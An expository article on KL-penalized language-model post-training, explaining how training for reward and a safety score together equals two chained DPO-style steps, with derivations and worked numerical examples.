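# When training a language model for reward and safety together equals training it in two steps

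## KL-penalized training, safety scores and direct preference optimization

A large language model first learns to predict text. Its developers then train it further so that its answers are useful and do little harm. Most methods for this later phase, known as alignment or post-training, rely on human judgements. People compare pairs of answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Usefulness and safety often conflict, so developers may collect separate judgements for each. They can then train the model for both at once, using a weighted sum of a usefulness score and a safety score, or train it first for usefulness and then for safety.

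A very common form of training penalizes the model for drifting from a fixed starting point. Under this penalty, training for reward and safety together has the same optimum as training for them in two steps. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (Wachi, Tran and colleagues, 2024) builds a training method on this fact. The proof is short, but it concerns exact optima, which real training runs on finite data only approximate.

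### The penalized objective

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. For a language model, the action is a whole response. We write $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the model answers prompt $x$ with response $y$. The model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the vocabulary is finite and the length is capped, there are finitely many responses, so a sum over all $y$ is well defined, even though no computer could carry it out.

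The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the fixed model from which training measures drift. Usually it is the supervised fine-tuned model, meaning the pretrained model after it has learned to imitate good example answers. The measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

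The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise, by Gibbs' inequality. It is also asymmetric. When the trained policy comes first, as it does here, researchers call it the reverse KL divergence, and the average is over responses that the trained policy produces. The divergence therefore grows large when the policy often produces responses that the reference model almost never would, but stays modest when the policy only stops producing some of the reference model's usual responses.

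Now let $r(x,y)$ be a reward, a number that is higher for better responses. Training maximizes

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

averaged over prompts. The positive number $\beta$ is the penalty strength, and a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

Training penalizes drift because the reward is normally a learned model of human judgement, and a policy that maximizes it without restraint may exploit its errors. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this reason. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) adds that the penalty preserves variety, since an unpenalized policy tends to collapse onto a few high-reward answers.

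The same objective also covers rewards that a program can check, such as the correctness of a mathematical answer. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that only the source of $r$ changes. The standard reinforcement learning algorithms for this objective, such as PPO (proximal policy optimization), optimize surrogates that approximate $J$, but the discussion below concerns $J$ itself.

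### The optimum is an exponential tilt

The best policy under $J$ has a closed form. Each prompt has its own distribution over responses, so it is enough to solve the problem for one prompt. Rafailov and colleagues proceed by writing the divergence as an average and collecting everything under one logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

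The right-hand side almost has the form of a KL divergence. The trouble is that the values in the denominator, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, do not sum to one over all responses, so they are not probabilities. Call their sum $Z(x)$ and divide by it:

$$Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad \pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

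Now $\pi_r$ is a proper distribution, and substituting it gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_r).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The second is never positive and is zero only when $\pi = \pi_r$, so $\pi_r$ is the unique optimum. The identity, which also appears in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026), implies that any other policy falls short of the best achievable value by exactly $\beta$ times its divergence from $\pi_r$.

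*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) calls $\pi_r$ an exponential tilt of the reference model. Tilting a distribution by a score means multiplying each probability by $e^{\text{score}/\beta}$ and then rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one. $Z$ does the rescaling. It depends on the prompt, the reference model, the reward and the penalty strength, but is the same for every response to a given prompt. The paper's $\beta$ is the reciprocal of the one here, so a larger $\beta$ in its formulas means more drift.

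For example, suppose a prompt asks for help with a household repair and only three responses are possible: a refusal, a careful answer, and a fuller answer that includes a dangerous shortcut. The probabilities and rewards below are invented.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Tilted, $\beta = 1$ | Tilted, $\beta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.50 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Careful answer | 0.30 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
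| Fuller, dangerous answer | 0.20 | 2 | 0.53 | 0.80 |

With $\beta = 1$, the factors are $1$, $e$ and $e^2$, and $Z$ is about 2.79. Halving $\beta$ to $1/2$ squares the factors, and the dangerous answer, which has the highest reward, then gets four fifths of the probability.

Two properties of the tilt matter later. The ratio between the probabilities of two responses does not involve $Z$:

$$\frac{\pi_r(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_r(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\; e^{(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))/\beta}$$

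Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change the optimal policy, because it multiplies both the numerator and $Z$ by the same factor. Rafailov and colleagues therefore treat two rewards as equivalent when they differ only by a function of the prompt.

The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ in place of the likelihood. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets training this way, as updating the reference model on evidence about which responses are good.

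### Adding a safety score

A single reward captures two kinds of judgement poorly, so Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, had crowdworkers rank the same pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. In their example, a user asks how to become a serial killer. The answer that complies ranks higher for helpfulness because it is more complete and better organized, while the answer that refuses and mentions the legal risks ranks higher for harmlessness. An annotator who could give only one ranking would have to decide how to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness, and different annotators would decide differently.

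The second ranking yields a second function of prompt and response, the safety score $g(x,y)$, where higher means safer. A developer can then ask for the best penalized reward among policies that are safe enough on average:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[g] \ge b$$

The threshold $b$ is the lowest average safety that the developer accepts.

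Many papers, such as *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), instead use a cost $c$ that is higher for more harmful responses, and require the expected cost to be at most a threshold $\tau$. The two forms are the same problem, with $g = -c$ and $b = -\tau$. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) makes this conversion by flipping the sign of the public Safe RLHF cost model's output.

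The constraint limits only the average cost, so a policy that satisfies it can still occasionally produce a harmful answer. Dai and colleagues first require every possible response to stay within the permitted cost, but drop this requirement because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee it.

The standard tool for such problems is a Lagrange multiplier, a non-negative number $\lambda$ that acts as a price on safety:

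$$L(\pi, \lambda) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[g] - b\big)$$

Suppose that for each policy we minimize $L$ over $\lambda \ge 0$. If the policy violates the constraint, the last bracket is negative, so $L$ falls without limit as $\lambda$ grows. If the policy satisfies the constraint, $L$ is smallest at $\lambda = 0$, where it equals the original objective. Maximizing the result over policies is therefore equivalent to solving the constrained problem.

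We can reverse the order by fixing $\lambda$ first and then choosing the policy. The answer stays the same because the penalized reward is concave in $\pi$ and the constraint is linear, provided that at least one policy strictly satisfies the constraint (Slater's condition). Without these conditions, reversing the order can change the answer. Wachi and colleagues regard Slater's condition as mild, since a policy that refuses anything doubtful will normally meet it. When the conditions hold, there is a value $\lambda^\star$ at which the constrained optimum also maximizes $L$.

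Regrouping the terms shows what has happened to the reward:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[r + \lambda g] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \lambda b$$

For a fixed $\lambda$ the final term is a constant. What remains is the objective $J$ from before, with the combined reward $r + \lambda g$ in place of $r$, so its optimum is again a tilt:

$$\pi_{r+\lambda g}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_{r+\lambda g}(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y) + \lambda\, g(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

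Suppose that in the household example the dangerous answer has a safety score of $-2$ and the other two have a score of $0$. With $\lambda = 1$ and $\beta = 1$, the combined rewards are 0 for the refusal, 1 for the careful answer and 0 for the dangerous one. The tilted probabilities become 0.33, 0.54 and 0.13, respectively. The reward alone had raised the dangerous answer's probability to 0.53.

Some papers start from the combined reward and never mention a multiplier. In *BSO*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) subtract a constant $C$ from the reward of every response labeled "unsafe". This is the same construction with $\lambda = C$ and with $g$ equal to $-1$ for unsafe responses and $0$ for safe ones. Huang and colleagues warn that an arbitrary $\lambda$ may not solve the constrained problem, because it gives the optimum for a trade-off between reward and safety that may not be the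 one the threshold $b$ requires. The equality between one-step and two-step training, however, holds for any fixed non-negative $\lambda$.

### From comparisons to scores

Annotators do not hand over values of $r$ or $g$. They say which of two responses they prefer, and a statistical model has to connect such choices to scores. Nearly all of this literature uses the Bradley–Terry model, which also serves to rate players from the results of their games. It gives the probability that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ as

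$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1 + e^{-t})$ is the logistic function. Equal rewards mean an even chance. A lead of one point means that the better response wins about 73% of comparisons, and a lead of two points about 88%.

Developers learn a reward from data by choosing the function that makes the recorded choices most probable. If $y_w$ is the preferred response in a pair and $y_l$ the rejected one, they minimize the average of $-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$. They can fit a safety score the same way, using pairs that annotators ranked by harmlessness.

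The preference model depends only on differences between scores, so comparisons cannot identify a constant added to the scores of all responses to a prompt. This constant doesn't affect the tilt, as shown above, but it matters for the constraint, because an unknown shift in $g$ also shifts the average that has to clear the threshold $b$. Dai and colleagues fix the zero point by having annotators also mark each response as safe or unsafe, and by training the cost model to put the boundary at zero. Huang and colleagues instead require the trained model to beat the reference model's average safety by a set margin, which works because the shift cancels when one average is subtracted from the other.

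### Direct preference optimization

Traditionally, developers fit a reward model to the comparisons and then run reinforcement learning against it, which takes a lot of compute and is often unstable. Rafailov and colleagues found that the closed-form optimum makes both steps unnecessary, and called the resulting method direct preference optimization (DPO).

Take the formula for the tilt and solve it for the reward:

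$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Taken alone this is of little use, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears in both and drops out:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\right)$$

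Everything on the right is a probability that a language model can compute for a given response. So one can put a trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi_r$ and adjust it until the recorded preferences become as probable as possible. The quantity $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ is the implicit reward of this policy. For each pair in the data, let $\Delta_\theta$ be the implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. The DPO loss is

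$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log \sigma(\Delta_\theta)\big],$$

with the average taken over the dataset. The reference model and the penalty strength enter it through the implicit reward. It is an ordinary classification loss, of the kind one would use to teach a network to tell two categories apart. Training with it requires no reward model and no sampling from the policy.

The implicit reward is positive for responses that training has made more likely and negative for those it has made less likely. Each training step raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, most strongly for pairs that the implicit reward still ranks in the wrong order. When Rafailov and colleagues left out this weighting, the model could degenerate.

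Rafailov and colleagues prove that the change of variables does not restrict which rewards DPO can represent, as long as the reference model gives every response positive probability. Every reward then has exactly one representation as an implicit reward, up to a constant per prompt. With enough suitable data and a flexible enough model, the policy that minimizes the DPO loss is therefore the tilt $\pi_r$.

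Lee, Sim and colleagues (2026) come close to this ideal in a small test in *FestDPO*. They adapted DPO to generators whose probabilities have to be estimated from samples, and labelled pairs of one-dimensional data points with a reward they had chosen, so they knew the correct tilt. All four generators they trained ended at a KL divergence of about 0.003 from it. However, a distribution on a line is much easier to fit than one over paragraphs of text.

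### One run or two

Suppose a developer has one dataset of pairs ranked by helpfulness and another of pairs ranked by safety, and wants the policy $\pi_{r+\lambda g}$. A single ordinary DPO run would need pairs ranked by the combined reward, which nobody collects. Safe RLHF instead trains a reward model and a cost model, then runs PPO while adjusting $\lambda$. This is more complex than the pipeline that DPO was meant to replace. Wachi and colleagues describe two extensions of DPO that work with weighted sums of reward and safety. Both need each response to be judged for reward and safety. One still trains separate reward and safety models, and the other repeats DPO as it updates $\lambda$. The single-stage losses of Nguyen and colleagues are simpler but still need a safety label on each response in the helpfulness data.

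It would be far simpler to run DPO on the helpfulness pairs and then, starting from the resulting model, on the safety pairs. Can these two runs replace one run on the combined reward?

Wachi and colleagues argue that training for reward and safety in two steps can be equivalent to training for both together, and they base their method, SACPO (Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Policy Optimization), on this result. SACPO aligns a model with one score, then realigns it with the other, using the model from the first step as the new reference model and adjusting the penalty strength. Wachi and colleagues derive the second step from the same closed-form optimum that Nguyen and colleagues use to build their own losses. This makes it hard to defend Nguyen and colleagues' criticism of such multi-stage training as an ad hoc way of adding safety to DPO, without a principled derivation, in the case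 of SACPO. It is more reasonable to doubt whether the derivation holds in practice, with real data and optimizers.

If the two steps are equivalent to one, training in two steps has several practical advantages. The datasets can come from different annotators and need not share any prompts. They can also have different formats, since Wachi and colleagues allow a step to use Kahneman–Tversky optimization, a relative of DPO that learns from single responses marked as desirable or undesirable. The developer can test the model after the first step and, if the second goes wrong, repeat only the second. Someone else may also have done the first step. Many openly available models have already gone through preference training on data that their makers never released, so outsiders cannot rerun that training with a safety score added to the reward. They can still realign the finished model for safety,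 which requires only the model and a set of safety comparisons.

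## Why one combined step equals two chained steps

In exact theory, two training runs can replace one because $e^{a+b} = e^a e^b$. Tilting a distribution by the sum of two scores therefore has the same effect as tilting it by the first score and then by the second.

### The theorem and its proof

Wachi and colleagues state the result, their Theorem 1, for the constrained problem. Let $\lambda^\star$ be the multiplier that belongs to the safety threshold $b$. The policy with the best penalized reward among those that meet the threshold is then

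$$\pi^\star(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Y(x)}\, \pi_r(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{\lambda^\star}{\beta}\, g(x,y)\right), \qquad Y(x) = \frac{Z_{r+\lambda^\star g}(x)}{Z_r(x)}.$$

This is a tilt of the reward-aligned model $\pi_r$ by the safety score. The original reference model enters only through $\pi_r$.

The proof starts from the optimum for the combined reward and rearranges it. For any $\lambda$,

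$$
\begin{aligned}
\pi_{r+\lambda g}(y \mid x) &= \frac{1}{Z_{r+\lambda g}(x)}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y) + \lambda g(x,y)}{\beta}\right) \\
&= \frac{1}{Z_{r+\lambda g}(x)}\, \Big[\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\Big]\, e^{\lambda g(x,y)/\beta} \\
&= \frac{Z_r(x)}{Z_{r+\lambda g}(x)}\; \pi_r(y \mid x)\, e^{\lambda g(x,y)/\beta}.
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line is the formula for the tilt. The second splits the exponential into two factors. In the third, the bracket becomes $Z_r(x)\,\pi_r(y \mid x)$, which is the definition of $\pi_r$ multiplied through by its normalizer. The remaining factor, $1/Y(x)$, depends on the prompt but not the response. Setting $\lambda = \lambda^\star$ gives the theorem.

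A second round of training would also produce this policy. Suppose this round takes $\pi_r$ as its reference model and maximizes $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[g] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_r)$. This objective has the same form as the earlier penalized objective, so its optimum is proportional to $\pi_r(y \mid x)\, e^{\lambda g(x,y)/\beta}$. Since $\pi_{r+\lambda g}$ is a probability distribution proportional to the same function, it is that optimum. $Y(x)$ is therefore the average of $e^{\lambda g/\beta}$ over the reward-aligned model's responses. Training doesn't require computing this average, because it cancels in the DPO loss, as $Z_r(x)$ did in the first step.

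A model trained on safety comparisons learns $g$ rather than $\lambda g$, so in practice a developer divides the second objective by $\lambda$ and trains with penalty strength $\beta/\lambda$. This doesn't change the optimum.

The proof holds for any fixed weight because it does not require $\lambda^\star$ to be the right multiplier for a threshold. It also doesn't depend on the Bradley–Terry model, which matters only when a developer has to learn the scores from comparisons. It does depend on the KL divergence. Wachi and colleagues note that the optimum does not factor in this way under other divergences.

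The Bayesian interpretation in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* makes the result intuitive. The reward-aligned model is the posterior after updating on one piece of evidence, the reward, and it can serve as the prior for a second, $e^{\lambda g/\beta}$. Updating on the two in turn gives the same posterior as updating on both at once.

### Both objectives rank every policy alike

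Theorem 1 compares only the two optima, but a stronger statement holds for the objectives themselves. The derivation of the tilt gave an identity for every policy, including bad ones. Averaged over prompts, it is

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x[\log Z_r(x)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_r).$$

Adding $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[g]$ to both sides gives

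$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\pi[r + \lambda g] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}_{\text{combined objective}} = \underbrace{\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[g] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_r)}_{\text{second-step objective}} + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x[\log Z_r(x)].$$

The last term does not contain $\pi$, so the two objectives differ by a constant. The difference in value between any two policies is therefore the same under both objectives.

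A neural network of a given size cannot represent every distribution over responses, so it may be unable to represent the tilt $\pi_{r+\lambda g}$. The second proof covers this case, which the first leaves open. Because the two objectives rank all policies in the same order, they share the same best policy among those the network can represent. The equivalence still requires the second step to start from the exact $\pi_r$.

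The identity also holds for policies that can produce responses the reference model never produces. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) includes this case, where the divergence is infinite and both sides equal minus infinity.

*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) derives the optimum of the penalized objective, along with several classical theorems, from one fact about tilts. For any two tilts of the same base distribution and any third distribution $\pi$, the difference between $\pi$'s divergences from the two tilts is a constant plus a linear function of $\pi$'s average scores. The identity above is the case in which one tilt is $\pi_r$ and the other is $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ itself, which is a tilt with all scores zero. According to Dymetman, control theorists knew the exponential formula by the mid-2000s, and researchers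 who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

### The constrained problem as a projection

The same identity simplifies the problem with a safety threshold. Its left side is the penalized reward, and its right side is a constant minus $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_r)$. Maximizing the penalized reward is therefore the same as minimizing the divergence from $\pi_r$, and the constrained problem becomes

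$$\min_\pi\; \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[g] \ge b.$$

In other words, the constrained optimum is the policy closest to the reward-aligned model $\pi_r$ among those that are safe enough on average. Neither the reward nor $\beta$ appears in this problem, because $\pi_r$ already contains all the information about them that the second step requires. Outsiders can therefore realign a finished model without its reward data, provided the model is close to the exact $\pi_r$.

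Statisticians call this an information projection. When the constraint limits an average, the closest distribution is again an exponential tilt. *ReSPO* (2026), which uses an information projection in a different training problem, credits this solution to Imre Csiszár's 1975 work.

This can be checked without Lagrange multipliers. Dymetman does so for constraints that fix an average exactly, and the argument extends to a minimum. Suppose that $\pi^\star$ is the tilt of $\pi_r$ by $\lambda g$, with $\lambda \ge 0$ chosen so that the average safety score is exactly $b$. Writing out the logarithms gives, for any policy $\pi$,

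$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_r) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^\star) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi^\star \,\|\, \pi_r) + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[g] - b\big).$$

If $\pi$ meets the threshold, the last term is nonnegative. The first term on the right is also nonnegative, and it is zero only when $\pi = \pi^\star$. So every other policy that meets the threshold is farther from $\pi_r$ than $\pi^\star$ is. If $\pi_r$ already meets the threshold, the closest safe policy is $\pi_r$ itself and $\lambda^\star = 0$.

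An early application to language models, *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (2020), looks for the distribution closest to a pretrained model among those whose averages meet set requirements. In one example, every text must be about sports and half of the texts must mention a female character. The safety step solves the same kind of problem, but measures distance from a model already trained for reward.

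### Three responses, worked through

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. Response A is helpful but harmful, B is helpful and safe, and C is a refusal. The penalty strength is $\beta = 1$ and the safety weight is $\lambda = 2$. The rewards $r$ for A, B and C are $\ln 4$, $\ln 2$ and $0$, so the factors $e^r$ are 4, 2 and 1. The safety score $g$ is $-(\ln 8)/2$ for A and $0$ for the others, so the safety factor $e^{\lambda g}$ is $1/8$ for A and $1$ for B and C.

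| Response | $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | Times $e^{r}$ | After step one | Times $e^{\lambda g}$ | After step two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: helpful, harmful | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.714 | 0.089 | 0.238 |
| B: helpful, safe | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.214 | 0.214 | 0.571 |
| C: refusal | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.071 | 0.071 | 0.190 |
| Sum | 1 | 2.8 | 1 | 0.375 | 1 |

Step one multiplies the reference probabilities by the reward factors and divides the products by their sum, $Z_r = 2.8$. Step two multiplies the resulting probabilities by the safety factors and divides the new products by their sum, $Y = 0.375$.

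The combined step uses the factors $4 \times \tfrac18 = 0.5$, $2$ and $1$. Multiplying the reference probabilities by these gives 0.25, 0.6 and 0.2, which sum to 1.05. Dividing by 1.05 gives 0.238, 0.571 and 0.190, the same policy as the two chained steps. The product of the two chained steps' normalizers also equals the combined normalizer, since $2.8 \times 0.375 = 1.05$.

The safety step preserves what the model learned about B and C in the reward step. The reference model favours B over C by 1.5 to 1, and the reward step doubles this to 3 to 1. B and C have the same safety score, so the safety step leaves the ratio at 3 to 1. Both become more likely as A's probability shrinks.

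The projection gives the same result. Only A has a nonzero safety score, so a threshold on average safety is a cap on the probability of A. A cap of 0.238 corresponds to $\lambda = 2$. The closest policy to $\pi_r$ under this cap lowers A's probability to 0.238 and scales up the other two probabilities in proportion.

We can also check the claim that the objectives rank all policies in the same order here. The next table gives each objective's value for four policies.

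| Policy | Combined objective | Second-step objective |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −0.14 | −1.17 |
| Reward-aligned model | −0.46 | −1.49 |
| Policy after step two | 0.05 | −0.98 |
| Always refuse | −1.61 | −2.64 |

The columns differ in every row by the constant $\beta \log Z_r = \ln 2.8 \approx 1.03$. The reward-aligned model scores worse than the reference model under both objectives because it gives the harmful answer more often.

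### Either order, and any number of objectives

Multiplication does not depend on order, so the safety step can come first. In the example, tilting the reference model by $\lambda g$ gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.111, 0.533 and 0.356. Tilting that model by the reward then gives 0.238, 0.571 and 0.190, the same as before. Wachi and colleagues call this the commutative law, and *Vulnerability Mitigation for Safety-Aligned Language Models via Debiasing* (2025) also treats the theorem as justifying either order.

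The reward step must use a penalty strength of $\beta$ and the safety step $\beta/\lambda$, whichever comes first. A developer who swapped the datasets but not the penalties would be training toward a different policy.

The intermediate models also differ. With safety first, the harmful answer has a probability of 0.111 after step one, and the reward step raises it to 0.238. A model that meets the safety threshold when tested between the steps may therefore fail to meet it at the end. The developer has to choose $\lambda$ for the final policy, even if the safety step comes first.

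For more than two objectives, Wachi and colleagues define an alignment operator. For any score $f$, the operator $\mathcal{T}_f$ takes a policy and returns its tilt:

$$\mathcal{T}_f\,\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_f(x;\pi)}\, \pi(y \mid x)\, e^{f(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z_f(x;\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, e^{f(x,y)/\beta}.$$

With safety scores $g_1, \dots, g_n$, each with its own threshold and multiplier, the constrained optimum is

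$$\pi^\star = \mathcal{T}_{\lambda_n^\star g_n} \circ \cdots \circ \mathcal{T}_{\lambda_1^\star g_1}\, \pi_r.$$

The operators act from right to left, each on the output of the one before. The proof repeats the factoring argument, splitting off one exponential at a time. The published theorem includes an extra normalizing factor, but it always equals one because each operator already returns a normalized distribution.

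Applying $\mathcal{T}_h$ and then $\mathcal{T}_f$ is the same as applying a single operator, $\mathcal{T}_f \circ \mathcal{T}_h = \mathcal{T}_{f+h}$. The order of the steps therefore doesn't matter, since $f + h = h + f$. Every step can also be undone exactly, because $\mathcal{T}_{-f}$ reverses $\mathcal{T}_f$. A third step that used the safety score with its sign reversed would return the safe model to $\pi_r$. Wachi and colleagues acknowledge that people could use their core idea to make models less safe.

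Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR*, show that $K$ exact steps on the same reward, each starting from the last model and using it as the reference, equal a single step with a weaker penalty, $\beta/K$. In the example, a second pass on the reward would raise the harmful answer's probability from 0.714 to 0.851, the same value that one pass from the original model with $\beta = 1/2$ would give. A chain can therefore move far from the first model even if each step stays close to its own reference.

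In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove the same formula by induction and make use of this drift. They compared two ways of training by exact gradient ascent on a toy problem with one prompt and 102 responses. With a fixed reference model and a weak penalty, the average reward reached 0.99 out of 1 after 7,364 gradient steps. With a stronger penalty and a new reference model every 100 steps, reaching the same average took 2,911 steps. The run with the fixed reference model was slower because it first moved probability away from the best response and towards the second best. Training methods that have the same optimum in theory can thus differ greatly in how quickly an optimizer reaches it, even without any noise in the data.

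### The reward can fall in the second step

The theorem does not guarantee that the second step preserves the gains of the first. In the three-response example, the average reward rises from 0.90 for the reference model to 1.14 after the reward step, then falls to 0.73 after the safety step, below where it started. The average safety score falls from −0.52 to −0.74 after the reward step, then rises to −0.25 after the safety step.

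This drop in reward is expected. The combined step produces the same policy, so its average reward is also 0.73. The harmful response has the highest reward, and the safety term with $\lambda = 2$ lowers its probability enough to cause the drop. A developer who finds the drop too large can choose a smaller $\lambda$, but switching to one-step training would not reduce it.

As the safety tilt grows from zero to full strength, the average reward changes at a rate proportional to the covariance of the reward $r$ and the safety score $g$ under the current policy. The average reward therefore falls when safer responses tend to have lower rewards, and rises in the opposite case. The average safety score never falls during the safety step, because its rate of change is proportional to its own variance, which can't be negative. Shu and colleagues give this case of the rule.

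The penalized reward, by contrast, falls whenever the second step changes the policy, because $\pi_r$ is the only policy that maximizes it. By the identity above, it falls by exactly $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^\star \,\|\, \pi_r)$. In the example it drops from 1.03 to 0.54. A small loss of helpfulness after the safety step is therefore not evidence against the theorem. Wachi and colleagues observed such a loss in their trained models.

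Some sequential methods are designed for a different purpose. *SPO* (2024) trains a model on one kind of preference after another and is meant to preserve its alignment on the earlier ones. From the second round on, its target policy depends on both the current reference model and the rewards from previous rounds. The reference model is already tilted towards those rewards, so tilting towards them again gives them extra weight. A developer may want this, but the result is the optimum for a different weighted sum, which favours the earlier objectives more than $r + \lambda g$ does.

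## How the penalty strength rescales in the second step

The safety step maximizes $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[g] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_r)$, but DPO has no setting for $\lambda$, the weight on safety. Its loss takes a dataset, a reference model and a penalty strength. The safety comparisons in the dataset don't depend on $\lambda$, so the developer has to adjust the penalty strength to account for it.

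### Dividing by the safety weight

For any $\lambda > 0$,

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[g] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_r) = \lambda\left(\mathbb{E}_\pi[g] - \frac{\beta}{\lambda}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_r)\right).$$

The factor in front doesn't change which policy is best, so the second step can train on $g$ alone with penalty strength $\beta/\lambda$.

The DPO loss leads to the same rule. Solving the second tilt for the safety score gives

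$$g(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{\lambda} \log \frac{\pi_{r+\lambda g}(y \mid x)}{\pi_r(y \mid x)} + \frac{\beta}{\lambda} \log Y(x),$$

and the last term cancels when we subtract the scores of two responses. Under the Bradley–Terry model, comparisons determine the size of a difference in $g$ as well as its sign. The factor in front of the logarithm then decides how far the policy must move to express that difference. Wachi and colleagues accordingly use $\beta/\lambda$ in the DPO loss for their second step.

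A heavier safety weight $\lambda$ means a weaker penalty in the second step. This penalty keeps the model close to $\pi_r$, the result of the first step, so weakening it lets the safety comparisons move the model further. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the penalty grows without limit and the model stays at $\pi_r$. As $\lambda$ grows, the penalty vanishes and the model concentrates on the safest responses that $\pi_r$ can produce.

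### Two arbitrary strengths

Suppose the reward step uses strength $\beta_1$ and the safety step uses $\beta_2$, with no plan connecting them. The two tilts multiply as before:

$$\pi \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\; e^{r/\beta_1}\, e^{g/\beta_2} = \pi_{\text{ref}}\; e^{(r + \lambda g)/\beta_1}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\beta_1}{\beta_2}$$

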